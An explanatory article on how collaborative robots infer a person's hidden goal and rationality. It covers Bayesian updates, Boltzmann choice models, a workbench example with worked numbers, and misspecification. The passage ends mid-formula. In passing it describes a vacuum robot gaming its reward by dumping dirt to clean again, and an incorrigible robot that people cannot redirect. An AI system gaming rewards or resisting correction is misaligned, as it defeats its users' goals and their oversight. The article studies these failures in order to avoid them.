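# Robot planning in shared workspaces when the person's goal and behaviour are both uncertain

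## The problem: helping someone whose goal you do not know

In human–robot collaboration, a robot works on a task next to a person, in the same space and at the same time. A typical example is an arm that holds parts at an assembly bench. The robot often isn't told the person's full goal, so it has to infer the goal from what the person does, and it usually has to act before the inference is certain. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) compares the person to a noisy signal source: gestures and motions come easily to people, but the robot has to decode them.

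A small example shows most of the difficulty. A person and a robot share a workbench with a broken device at each end. To repair a device, the person must bring a spare part, and the two must then work on the device together. The person wants to repair one device first but has not said which, and the robot has no reason to think either is more likely. The person also makes mistakes, such as stepping the wrong way or forgetting the part. The robot can go left, go right, or stay put and watch. The example simplifies a task from *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), in which the robot also starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each repair order.

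### Describing the bench to a planner

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: where the person and the robot are, which devices work, and whether the person is holding a part. The *actions* are the moves open to each of them, including waiting. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the planner tries to maximise the total. You et al. give 100 points once every device works. They subtract 2 for each action (the robot's waiting counts as one), 1 whenever the person waits while a device is still broken, and 20 for an invalid move. They add 10 if the person's preferred device is repaired first. The two candidate objectives differ only in which device earns this bonus. The objective is usually written θ, so here θ is either "left first" or "right first".

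A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. If the robot could observe θ and knew how the person acts, it would face a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which the whole state is observable and the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it. Because the robot cannot observe θ, the standard approach is to treat θ as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

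In a POMDP the robot acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe, given everything it has seen and done so far. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, defines a policy as a map from beliefs to actions. The robot at the bench cannot observe which device the person wants, so it needs a rule such as "if the probability of left is high enough, go left, and otherwise watch for another step". Such problems grow quickly. The full task of You and colleagues has only twelve grid cells and a third device that the robot services alone, yet it has 2,304 states and 49 combinations of actions.

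### Two things the robot does not know

Even if the robot knew that the person wants the left device first, it could not be sure of the person's next step, because people with the same goal act differently and can make mistakes. You et al. separate uncertainty about the person's objective from uncertainty about how a person with that objective chooses actions. The robot's assumption about how the person chooses actions is its *behaviour model*. A common choice is the Boltzmann or noisily rational model, in which a person picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) makes the same split for a software adviser, with one set of unknown parameters for what the user wants and another for the user's biases.

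The robot cannot settle the first question and then turn to the second. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), on a building task in which each partner has a private target, points out why: to learn about the target from an action, the robot needs a model of how a person with each possible target would act. So it has to keep a belief over pairs, each made of a goal θ and a behaviour model *m*. Its prediction of the person's next action *a* in state *s* is then

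$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{\theta}\sum_{m} b(\theta, m)\, P(a \mid s, \theta, m),$$

where $b(\theta, m)$ is the belief in the pair. In words: take each pair, ask how likely it makes the action, weight the answer by how much the robot believes in the pair, and add up. Once the person has acted, Bayes' rule multiplies each pair's belief by the probability it gave to that action and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe a joint belief of this form for a small drone flying near a walking person. The goal there is the place the person is heading for, and the behaviour model comes down to a single number, β, for how strongly the person favours better actions.

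Some invented numbers for the bench illustrate the sum. The person is either careful, stepping toward the preferred device nine times in ten, or distracted, stepping left or right at random. The robot assigns "careful" a probability of 0.8 regardless of the goal, and assumes that both the goal and the way of acting stay fixed during the job. The person steps left, then right.

| Goal | Way of acting | Belief at the start | Chance of a step left | Belief after a step left | Belief after left, then right |
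|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | Careful | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.295 |
| Left first | Distracted | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.205 |
| Right first | Careful | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.295 |
| Right first | Distracted | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.205 |

After the first step, the robot assigns probability 0.82 to "left first" and predicts another step left with probability 0.76, so the step right is unexpected. Either the person wants the device on the right and the first step was a slip, or the person wants the one on the left and the second step was a slip. The formula gives both explanations equal probability, so the robot's belief in each goal returns to 0.5. The robot has still learned about the person's behaviour, because the probability that the person is distracted has roughly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.41. If the person had taken two steps left before stepping right, the robot would still assign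 0.74 to "left first", and a slip would be the better explanation of the step right.

A small test by You and colleagues shows how much uncertainty about the person's behaviour matters in practice. Ten people played the repair task as a computer game with three versions of the robot, eight rounds with each. All three versions had the same uncertainty about the player's goal, but they planned for different degrees of erratic behaviour. The version that planned only for the player's best few actions finished the job in 16% of rounds, while the two that allowed for more error finished it in 81% and 75%. A common mistake was arriving at a device without the spare part. When the player turned back to fetch one, the first version had no plan for that behaviour and got stuck repeating itself, while the other two usually recovered. Ten players are too few to say much about the gap between 81% and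 75%, but the drop to 16% is hard to attribute to chance.

A robot may be unable to infer a person's goal even when the person makes no mistakes. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists noisy sensing among the obstacles, along with the many goals that begin with the same actions. At the bench, the person starts by fetching a spare part whichever device they plan to work on first, so the robot cannot infer the order from the walk to the toolbox.

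### Hurting the person, and doing the wrong job well

"Safety" has two meanings in this field, and a robot can have either kind without the other.

The first is physical. The robot should not hit anyone. Fisac and colleagues allow the drone to fly a path only if the predicted probability of a collision with the person stays below a threshold, 1% in their demonstration. The threshold is above zero because a realistic prediction gives some probability to many places where the person might be a few seconds from now, and a drone that had to avoid them all would hardly move. Treating people purely as things to avoid can also keep a robot from making progress. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes self-driving cars that plan this way and never manage to merge onto a highway.

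The second meaning concerns the objective. Suppose a robot at the bench keeps a metre away from the person's hands and moves smoothly, but repairs the right-hand device first when the person wanted the left. It has hurt nobody, but it has still failed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a starker example from a well-known AI textbook. If a vacuum robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, for ever. The fault is in the reward someone wrote, not in the robot. Dragan's remedy is for the robot to treat its objective as something inside the person's head rather than as given, and to treat what people do, including their attempts to write a reward function, as evidence about it.

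Inference does not remove the danger, because a robot can infer badly. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who build one of two block shapes together. The robot infers the goal in the usual way, by assuming that the person acts as if working alone. When the person wants one particular shape of the two, a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the other builds the wrong one whatever the person does next. The person can place a block on top, which belongs to the wrong shape, or at the side, which fits both shapes and is too weak a hint to overturn the robot's initial belief. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the person cannot redirect it by acting.

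The two kinds of failure share a cause. The robot uses the same predictive sum to choose which device to go to and to predict where the person's arm will be a second later, so if it is confident in the wrong goal, it may also reach into the space where the person is about to reach.

### Holding back costs something

A robot that is unsure of the person's goal can *defer*, which means letting the person decide, by waiting, asking, or proposing an action that the person may veto. At the bench, suppose the person follows the robot to whichever device it commits to, so that a wrong guess loses the bonus of 10. If the robot goes at once, with a belief of 0.5 in each device, it earns an average bonus of 5. If it watches one step first, its belief in the likelier device rises to 0.82 and the average bonus to 8.2. But it then arrives a step late, which loses 2 points for its own idle step and 1 for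 the person's wait. That leaves 5.2, so waiting is barely worth it, and with a bonus of 8 it would be a mistake. Watching a second step loses another 3 points and by itself does not raise the average bonus. If the first step was to the left, another step left confirms the choice the robot would have made anyway, and a step right returns its belief to 0.5.

How much an assistant should hold back depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives its software assistants a "noop", an action that does nothing, and one of its simple planning rules often selects it when the goal is unclear. In one of the test games, where the assistant opens doors for a player crossing a grid, the rule never selects it, because opening the wrong door is no worse than opening none and the assistant may as well guess. Some systems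 also keep working when they are in doubt. The robot in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) continues its current task when it is not confident enough about which task the person is heading for.

### Where the problem came from

The idea of inferring an objective from behaviour is older than its use in robots. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions a given control law could be optimising. Engineers call this question inverse optimal control. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the version for learning agents to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page extended abstract by Russell (1998). *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first methods for it and identified a problem that remains in the field, which is that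 many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. Likewise, someone who repairs the left device first may prefer that order or may not care.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes the person without taking part in the task. In 2007, Fern and colleagues introduced an assistant that acts while it is still working out the person's goal, and their 2014 paper develops the model in full. The model is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden. The person's policy need not be optimal, but the assistant must be given it or learn it. In the door game, the assistant cut the number of actions players needed by a little over half. Opening doors at random would have saved 25% of the actions, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

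Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, to be predicted. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a second player in what is now called the assistance game (they called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). Person and robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach, for instance by choosing a less efficient action that makes the goal clearer, and the robot has a reason to learn. The solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, but You and colleagues object that the person is supposed to follow the policy computed for them, which may be too complicated to explain or learn. Their own robot plans for a range of things the person might do, including mistakes.

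## How an imperfect action counts as evidence of a goal

To update its belief, the robot needs the probability of each action under each goal. We made up these numbers for the bench example in the last section. Nobody can write them down for every position of an arm, so the robot needs a formula that calculates them from the goal. Most work on this problem uses the Boltzmann model. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Bajcsy, 2019) cites Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice and a 2007 paper by Baker and colleagues on goal inference.

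### The Boltzmann model

Let $Q(s,a;\theta)$ be the *action value*: how good it is, for a person with goal θ, to take action *a* in state *s*. The model is then

$$P(a \mid s,\theta,\beta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}.$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. If one action is better than another by an amount Δ, the person picks it $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as often. Serious mistakes are therefore rarer than minor ones, which is the main reason to prefer this model to one with a fixed error rate.

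The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the person's choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches one. If one of two actions is better by 1, the person picks it with probability 0.62 at β = 0.5, 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 5. On this scale the careful person of the last section, who makes one wrong step in ten, has a β of about 2.2, and the distracted person has a β of zero.

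The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a particle has a certain energy. The particle is nearly always in its lowest-energy state at low temperature, but may be in almost any state at high temperature. Some papers therefore use a temperature *T* = 1/β. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) does so for the reverse problem, in which a pedestrian in a hallway guesses what the robot intends. There, a higher temperature means a less attentive pedestrian, and a completely distracted one learns nothing from the robot's path and finds all its possible intentions equally likely.

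### Where the action values come from

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition of the optimal action value, which is the total reward a person can expect from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The modelled person may make a mistake at this step but judges each option as if they will make no more mistakes.

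For someone walking to a known place, Fisac and colleagues compute the value of a step as minus the sum of its length and the straight-line distance that remains. If the goal is 5 metres away, a one-metre step toward it has value −1 − 4 = −5 and a one-metre step away has value −1 − 6 = −7, so the difference is 2. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses squared distances for a shopper walking to one of several grocery items. Its printed formula measures the distance from where the shopper stands now, which is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and the steps would carry no information about the goal. Presumably the formula was meant to use the distance from where the step leads.

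When the person's objective is a reward function rather than a place, the robot has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function to get its action values. This is the main computational burden of inverse reinforcement learning. Bajgar and colleagues avoid it by keeping a probability distribution over the action values and deriving the reward from them in a single step. The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the best action that can follow.

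The formula uses β only as a multiplier on differences in value, so β has no meaning apart from the unit of value. If the unit is half as large, every difference doubles and β has to halve. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and fixes one unit across all its games to keep β comparable. For the same reason, comparing the β of 10 in one robotics paper with the 1.5 in another means little. Because only the product of β and the difference in value matters, a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can look exactly like one who cares little but chooses carefully. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration reward, that is, a task in which the person's reward is already known.

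### The update on the bench

Suppose that a step toward the preferred device is worth 1 more than a step away from it. (The unit is chosen for convenience and is not the repair points of the last section.) The probability of a step toward the preferred device is then

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1},$$

which is 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 for β = 2 and 1.65/2.65 = 0.62 for β = 0.5.

The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each goal and sees one step left. With β = 2, Bayes' rule gives

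$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$$

After a second step left, the belief is 0.88 × 0.88 divided by (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12), or 0.98. With β = 0.5, the same two steps give 0.62 and then 0.73. The robot is nearly certain in the first case and only mildly inclined to the left in the second, purely because it assumes the person is less careful in the second.

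There is a shorter way to do this sum. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, write the comparison of two goals as

$$\log\frac{b(\theta_1)}{b(\theta_2)} = \beta \times (\text{difference in cost}) + \log\frac{b_0(\theta_1)}{b_0(\theta_2)},$$

where $b_0$ is the belief at the start and the difference in cost is how much less efficient the observed movement is for $\theta_2$ than for $\theta_1$. At the bench each step left adds β to the logarithm and each step right subtracts β, so only the surplus of left steps matters and not their order. A robot that commits at a belief of 0.9, the threshold Tung and colleagues use, needs a surplus of two steps if β is 2 and of five if β is 0.5. The shortcut works here because the two goals are mirror images, which makes the denominators of the Boltzmann formula equal. Where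 one goal leaves the person many good actions and the other only one, the denominators differ and the robot needs the full formula.

The equation also shows why the robot learned nothing about the order of repairs from the walk to the toolbox. The walk is equally good for both goals, so the difference in cost that β multiplies is zero. Increasing that difference yields more evidence from the same movement. Tung and colleagues did this by rearranging the objects on a table so that the paths to them separate early. In simulations with a noisy joystick user and eight objects to choose from, the robot's final guess was right in 25% of cases with random layouts and 54% with the best layout their search found. With five objects, the figures were 88% and 100%. In one scene with three objects, however, the robot took longer to commit to a guess in the improved layout.

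### Inferring the goal and β together

If the robot doesn't know β, it can keep a belief over pairs, as in the last section, with each pair made up of a goal and a value of β. In this example, four pairs each start with a belief of 0.25, and the person steps left, right, then left. Each new column is the result of applying Bayes' rule to the one before it. The probability of a step right is one minus the probability shown for a step left.

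| Pair | Probability of a step left | Start | After left | After left, right | After left, right, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.440 | 0.154 | 0.272 |
| Left first, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.346 | 0.430 |
| Right first, β = 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.154 | 0.037 |
| Right first, β = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.346 | 0.261 |
| *Total for "left first"* | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
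| *Total for β = 0.5* | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For the first step, the four products are 0.220, 0.156, 0.030 and 0.094. They sum to 0.5, so dividing by the sum doubles each one. For the step to the right, the products are 0.052, 0.117, 0.052 and 0.117, which sum to 0.34. For the last step, they are 0.136, 0.215, 0.018 and 0.130, which sum to 0.5 again.

The robot's final belief in "left first" is 0.70. If it had fixed β at 2, the first two steps would have cancelled each other out and the third would have brought the belief to 0.88. The robot gives another step left a probability of 0.61 when it infers β, compared with 0.79 when β is fixed.

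Only the step right gave evidence about β. Before the first and third steps, the two goals were equally likely, so a careful person and a careless one were equally likely to step left, and those steps gave no evidence about β. After the first step left, another step left was more likely than a step right, especially if the person was careful (β = 2), so the step right was evidence against the person being careful.

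The robot stores a probability for each pair of goal and β, so it can represent how the likely value of β depends on the goal. Separate beliefs about the goal and β would lose this connection. If the person wants the left device, they have made one mistake in three steps, and the probability that β is 0.5 is 0.61. If they want the right device, they have made two mistakes in three steps, and the probability that β is 0.5 is 0.88.

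Lu and colleagues use the same update for a robot that moves among walking people. In the notation used here it reads

$$b^{t+1}(\beta,\theta) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta, \beta)\; b^t(\beta,\theta)}{\sum_{\beta',\theta'} P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta', \beta')\; b^t(\beta',\theta')}.$$

The robot starts with equal belief in every pair of goal and β. It infers each action from two successive positions of the person. In the shop example, β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The experiments used five values of β and up to 21 goals, so the robot kept up to 105 probabilities for each person. A coarse list of β values is usually enough. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, did much better than one fixed value.

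### When the goal or β changes

The update above assumes that the person's goal and β stay the same throughout. Lu and colleagues say that both may change and describe them with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved quantity can change between observations. However, their printed update doesn't include such changes. Instead, they reset the belief to equal probabilities once a person leaves a goal. This works for someone who reaches a goal and then picks a new one, but not for someone who changes their mind on the way.

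Between observations, Fisac and colleagues move the belief about β slightly back toward equal probabilities, so that old evidence counts for less. They note that the goal can change in the same way. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) uses a table of probabilities for switching from one goal to another. Before each observation, the robot moves some of its belief from every goal to the others, then applies Bayes' rule as before.

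Even in the bench example, allowing for a change of goal has a large effect on the robot's belief. Suppose β is 2 and the person takes four steps left and then two right. If the robot assumes the goal cannot change, its belief in "left first" is 0.98 after all six steps, because left steps still outnumber right steps by two. If it allows a one-in-ten chance of a switch between steps, its belief falls to 0.51 after the first step right and to 0.12 after the second. Allowing for switches helps if the person has changed their mind, but it also makes the robot easier to mislead with two slips in a row.

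Yin and colleagues tested both kinds of adaptation on 500 simulated walks with 45 possible goals, in which the walker picked a new goal every 30 to 100 steps. They measured the average probability the robot gave to the true goal.

| What the robot allowed for | Average probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed β | 0.17 |
| Fixed goal, β inferred | 0.16 |
| Changing goal, fixed β | 0.31 |
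| Changing goal, β inferred | 0.34 |

Inferring β did not help a robot that assumed a fixed goal. When the walker turned toward a new goal, the robot could not distinguish the turn from noise, and its estimate of β became less accurate. The test favours the method, since goals changed often and the simulated walkers followed the Boltzmann formula that the robot was fitting. Still, the result suggests that a robot should allow for a change of goal before concluding that a person is erratic.

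### Two readings of β

β is traditionally interpreted as a measure of the person's attention and skill, so a low value means they are careless or distracted. Fisac and colleagues propose that β instead measures how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing, which they call *model confidence*. In their example, a person walks around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about. The detour is sensible but looks irrational under the drone's model, so the estimate of β drops and the drone becomes less sure where the person will go.

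The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but the robot's best next action may differ. Suppose the person at the bench steps left, right and left, and the robot now assigns a probability of 0.69 to the lower β. If β describes the person, the robot might store the estimate for tomorrow or offer a reminder about the spare part. If β describes the model, the low value would be a sign that the robot's model of the task is missing something. The person may have stepped right to move a cable, for example, in which case the reminder would be annoying and there would be no reason to carry the estimate over to the next job.

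The second reading is the safer default, because the robot cannot tell from three steps at a bench whether the person is careless or its model is incomplete. Lowering β makes the robot less certain in either case, but it does not add the missing goal to its list of possible goals, a problem discussed in the next section.

### What the model leaves out

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes are random, and the probability of each depends only on how much reward it loses. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that people's errors are often systematic. They write about training language models from human judgements, but the objection applies equally to a person sharing a workbench with a robot.

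Someone who always starts by stepping left out of habit, because the tools used to be there, will do so whichever device they want. Their first step carries no information about the goal, but a robot with β = 2 still moves its belief in "left first" to 0.88. Random errors tend to cancel as the robot sees more steps, while habitual ones add up. If the person wants the right device, lowering β makes the mistaken belief in "left first" grow more slowly, but it still grows with each habitual step left for any positive β. After three such steps, it is 0.998 with β = 2 and 0.82 with β = 0.5.

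One remedy is to learn from recordings how people behave, instead of deriving their behaviour from the goal. *GRAIL* (2026) does this for goal recognition by learning one policy for each candidate goal. It reports that these policies capture systematic deviations that methods assuming near-optimal behaviour treat as noise. The approach requires recorded demonstrations, and its advantage disappears when they are perfect or there are very few goals.

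The usual model also omits fatigue. A tired person's β falls during a shift, and their mistakes come in runs, but the model treats each choice as independent of the last once the goal and β are known. Fisac and colleagues' smoothing step can track a slow decline in β, but it doesn't represent a run of errors with a common cause, such as a misplaced part. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) replace β with a belief over a small set of complete human policies, which differ in how far the person reasons about the robot. The robot gradually gives old evidence less weight. The researchers have tested the method only in simulation, and the robot cannot identify a policy outside the set.

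The formula also doesn't describe someone who is still learning the task. It assumes that the person knows the value of each action and sometimes fails to pick the best one, but a beginner may choose carefully using wrong values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models the person as having their own estimate of the action values, which approaches the true values with experience.

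A simpler change to the model accounts for errors that have nothing to do with value. The survey of human feedback mentioned above describes a variant in which the person follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. With two actions, each then has a probability of at least 0.05 however low its value, so a single action, such as an absent-minded reach, can't multiply the odds between two goals by more than 19 or make the robot certain.

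### One β per person, or one per task?

Recent evidence on how people choose gives little support to measuring a person's β once and reusing it. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, people played simple choice games twice, six weeks apart. The researchers estimated how strongly differences in value guided each player's choices, which is close to what β measures. The consistency of this quantity between sessions was 0.11 in one game and 0.47 in two others, where 1 means perfect consistency.

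Values of β also transfer poorly from one task to another. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* compares inverse temperatures (values of β) between games played by the same people. Even for the most strongly correlated pair of games, the correlation was only 0.23 in absolute value, or about 0.35 after the researchers corrected for measurement noise. Even with the corrected figure, β in one game accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the other.

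Studies of people who rate language models' answers suggest the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' demographics and psychological traits did not predict which raters would be inconsistent in either of two datasets. In one dataset, the topic accounted for more of the variation than the rater did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that describing each rater's reliability with a single number is restrictive, because a rater may be reliable on some questions but not others.

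Horter and colleagues set β separately for each judgement. A language model estimates how likely it is that a judgement reflects a known bias, and β falls toward zero as that probability rises. The estimate depends on the person's answer as well as the situation, so a judgement that avoids a well-known bias still gets full weight. In their tests, models trained this way preferred biased answers less often, even when most of the training judgements were biased. A robot could similarly lower β for a step that the person takes while talking to a colleague, but it would need some way to detect the distraction.

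None of these people were working beside a robot, and β may be steadier in a physical job that someone does every day. But the results suggest estimating β separately for each task rather than treating it as a fixed trait of the person. On a short job the robot may not see enough steps to estimate β, so the starting guess matters, and it is probably better to guess low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that assuming too high a β made the inferred rewards worse, and in its comparisons getting β right mattered more when the default was too high than when it was too low. At the bench, the robot has to watch a few more steps if the guess is too low, but a single slip can send it to the wrong device if the guess is too high.

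## When the list of goals or the model of behaviour is wrong

So far, the robot at the bench has had the true goal on its list and a roughly correct model of how the person acts. Real robots can't rely on having either. *Misspecification* means that the true goal, or the true way of behaving, is not among those the robot considers. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only divides belief among the candidates, and their probabilities add up to one even if every candidate is wrong.

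A robot can't avoid the problem by assuming nothing, because behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

A person who keeps stepping left may want the left device first and usually choose the better step, or may want the right device first and usually choose the worse one. The Boltzmann model represents the second case with a negative β. Someone with β = −2 who wants the right device steps left with probability 0.88, the same as someone with β = 2 who wants the left one. The formula contains only the product of β and the action values, so reversing the sign of both doesn't change the probabilities.

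Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for any way of choosing actions. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. For each planner there is an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. It follows that

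$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so someone who pursues *R* with planner *p* behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite of *R* with the opposite planner. Other explanations fit just as well. The person may have no preferences and act this way regardless, or may want nothing except to make each movement they make.

Watching the person for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell described in 2000 is milder, because if the person acts optimally, the robot can remove much of it by observing them in other environments.

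The usual response to competing explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation with no preferences is among the simplest, because it needs only a description of the behaviour. The explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the reason the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the accepted explanation is longer but do not prove it. Their formal results hold only for "reasonable" programming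 languages, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

They conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that observation cannot supply. The robot at the bench makes two. It considers only two goals, and its prior over β includes no negative values. Suppose it instead gave β = −2 a probability of 0.1 and β = 2 a probability of 0.9. However many steps to the left it saw, its belief in "left first" would approach 0.9 but never exceed it. If it gave the two values equal probability, its belief would stay at 0.5. Any confidence above 0.5 therefore comes from the prior. People routinely and sensibly assume that a colleague is not working against their own wishes, but the robot hasn't learned this from the steps.

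Later, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn more of the behaviour model from data, using demonstrations from many similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the demonstrators' biases. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that no behaviour model will ever be completely accurate, so they ask how much inaccuracy the inference can tolerate.

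### When the true goal is missing

Suppose the person at the bench is sweeping the floor, which is not on the robot's list of goals, and steps left then right three times. Using the four pairs of goal and β from the last section, the robot ends up giving each device a probability of 0.5 of being the goal. Whichever device it assumes the person wants, it gives β = 0.5 a probability of 0.92. No goal on the list makes the person look competent, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

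Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a method on this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They treated β as model confidence, as earlier work had for walking people, and applied it to people guiding a robot arm. Each goal is a set of weights on features of a movement, such as its efficiency and a cup's distances from the table and a laptop. The robot updates a joint belief over weights and β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask what the person means, or ignore the input.

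In the first test, twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When the researchers asked them to protect the laptop, which was on the robot's list, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot's belief spread over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β.

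A demonstration can be analysed afterwards, but someone who pushes a moving arm expects it to respond at once. For such corrections the researchers used a faster estimate. The robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. Twisting the cup upright may also bring it a little closer, but wastes effort, so the person was probably trying to do something else. The robot then changes its weights by

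$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}),$$

where the bracket is the change in the features, α is the learning rate and *w* is the probability that the known features explain the push. With *w* = 1 this is ordinary learning from corrections, and with *w* = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

Twelve more people tried both versions while the arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The two versions did equally well in the half of the tasks where the robot's list included the feature that needed correcting. In the other half, the version that estimated *w* ended closer to the behaviour people had been told to teach (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unwanted learning. They did not feel that it understood the task any better, which makes sense because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong preference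 without teaching it the right one.

The method fails when a missing goal resembles one on the list. In another test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop. From those demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. The same would happen at the bench if the person took six steps left to reach the door. The robot would give "left first" a probability of 0.99 and infer that the person was careful. The only remedy Bobu and colleagues offer is more varied input. A robot with a longer list needs more of it, because almost any input will fit some goal on a long list.

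A low β may also mean that the list is complete and the behaviour model is wrong. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually. The robot's behaviour model favoured lowering it to table height immediately, so a single natural demonstration looked like a poor one. The method can't distinguish a wrong behaviour model from a missing goal.

### When many actions are nearly the same

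The Boltzmann model has a flaw even when the list of goals is complete and the person has no bias. The formula divides by a sum over all available actions, so the result depends on how many there are. Suppose one path leads to the left device and three nearly identical paths lead to the right one, round either side of a stool or over it. If all four are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 0.25, so it predicts that the person will go right three times in four, only because the three similar paths are counted separately. Economists have known of this problem with duplicates since Gerard Debreu described it in 1960.

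The formula also distorts the inference of goals when one device has more paths than the other. Suppose a path to the preferred device is worth 1 more than a path to the other, with β = 2 as before. If the person takes the only path to the left, the robot's belief in "left first" is 0.94. If they take one of the paths to the right, its belief in "right first" is only 0.77. With a single path each way, both numbers would be 0.88. The robot therefore infers too much from a path with few neighbours and too little from one with many.

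Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by the number of paths like it. For a path ξ with reward *R*(ξ), their model is

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp\big(R(\xi)\big)}{\int s(\xi,\xi')\,d\xi'},$$

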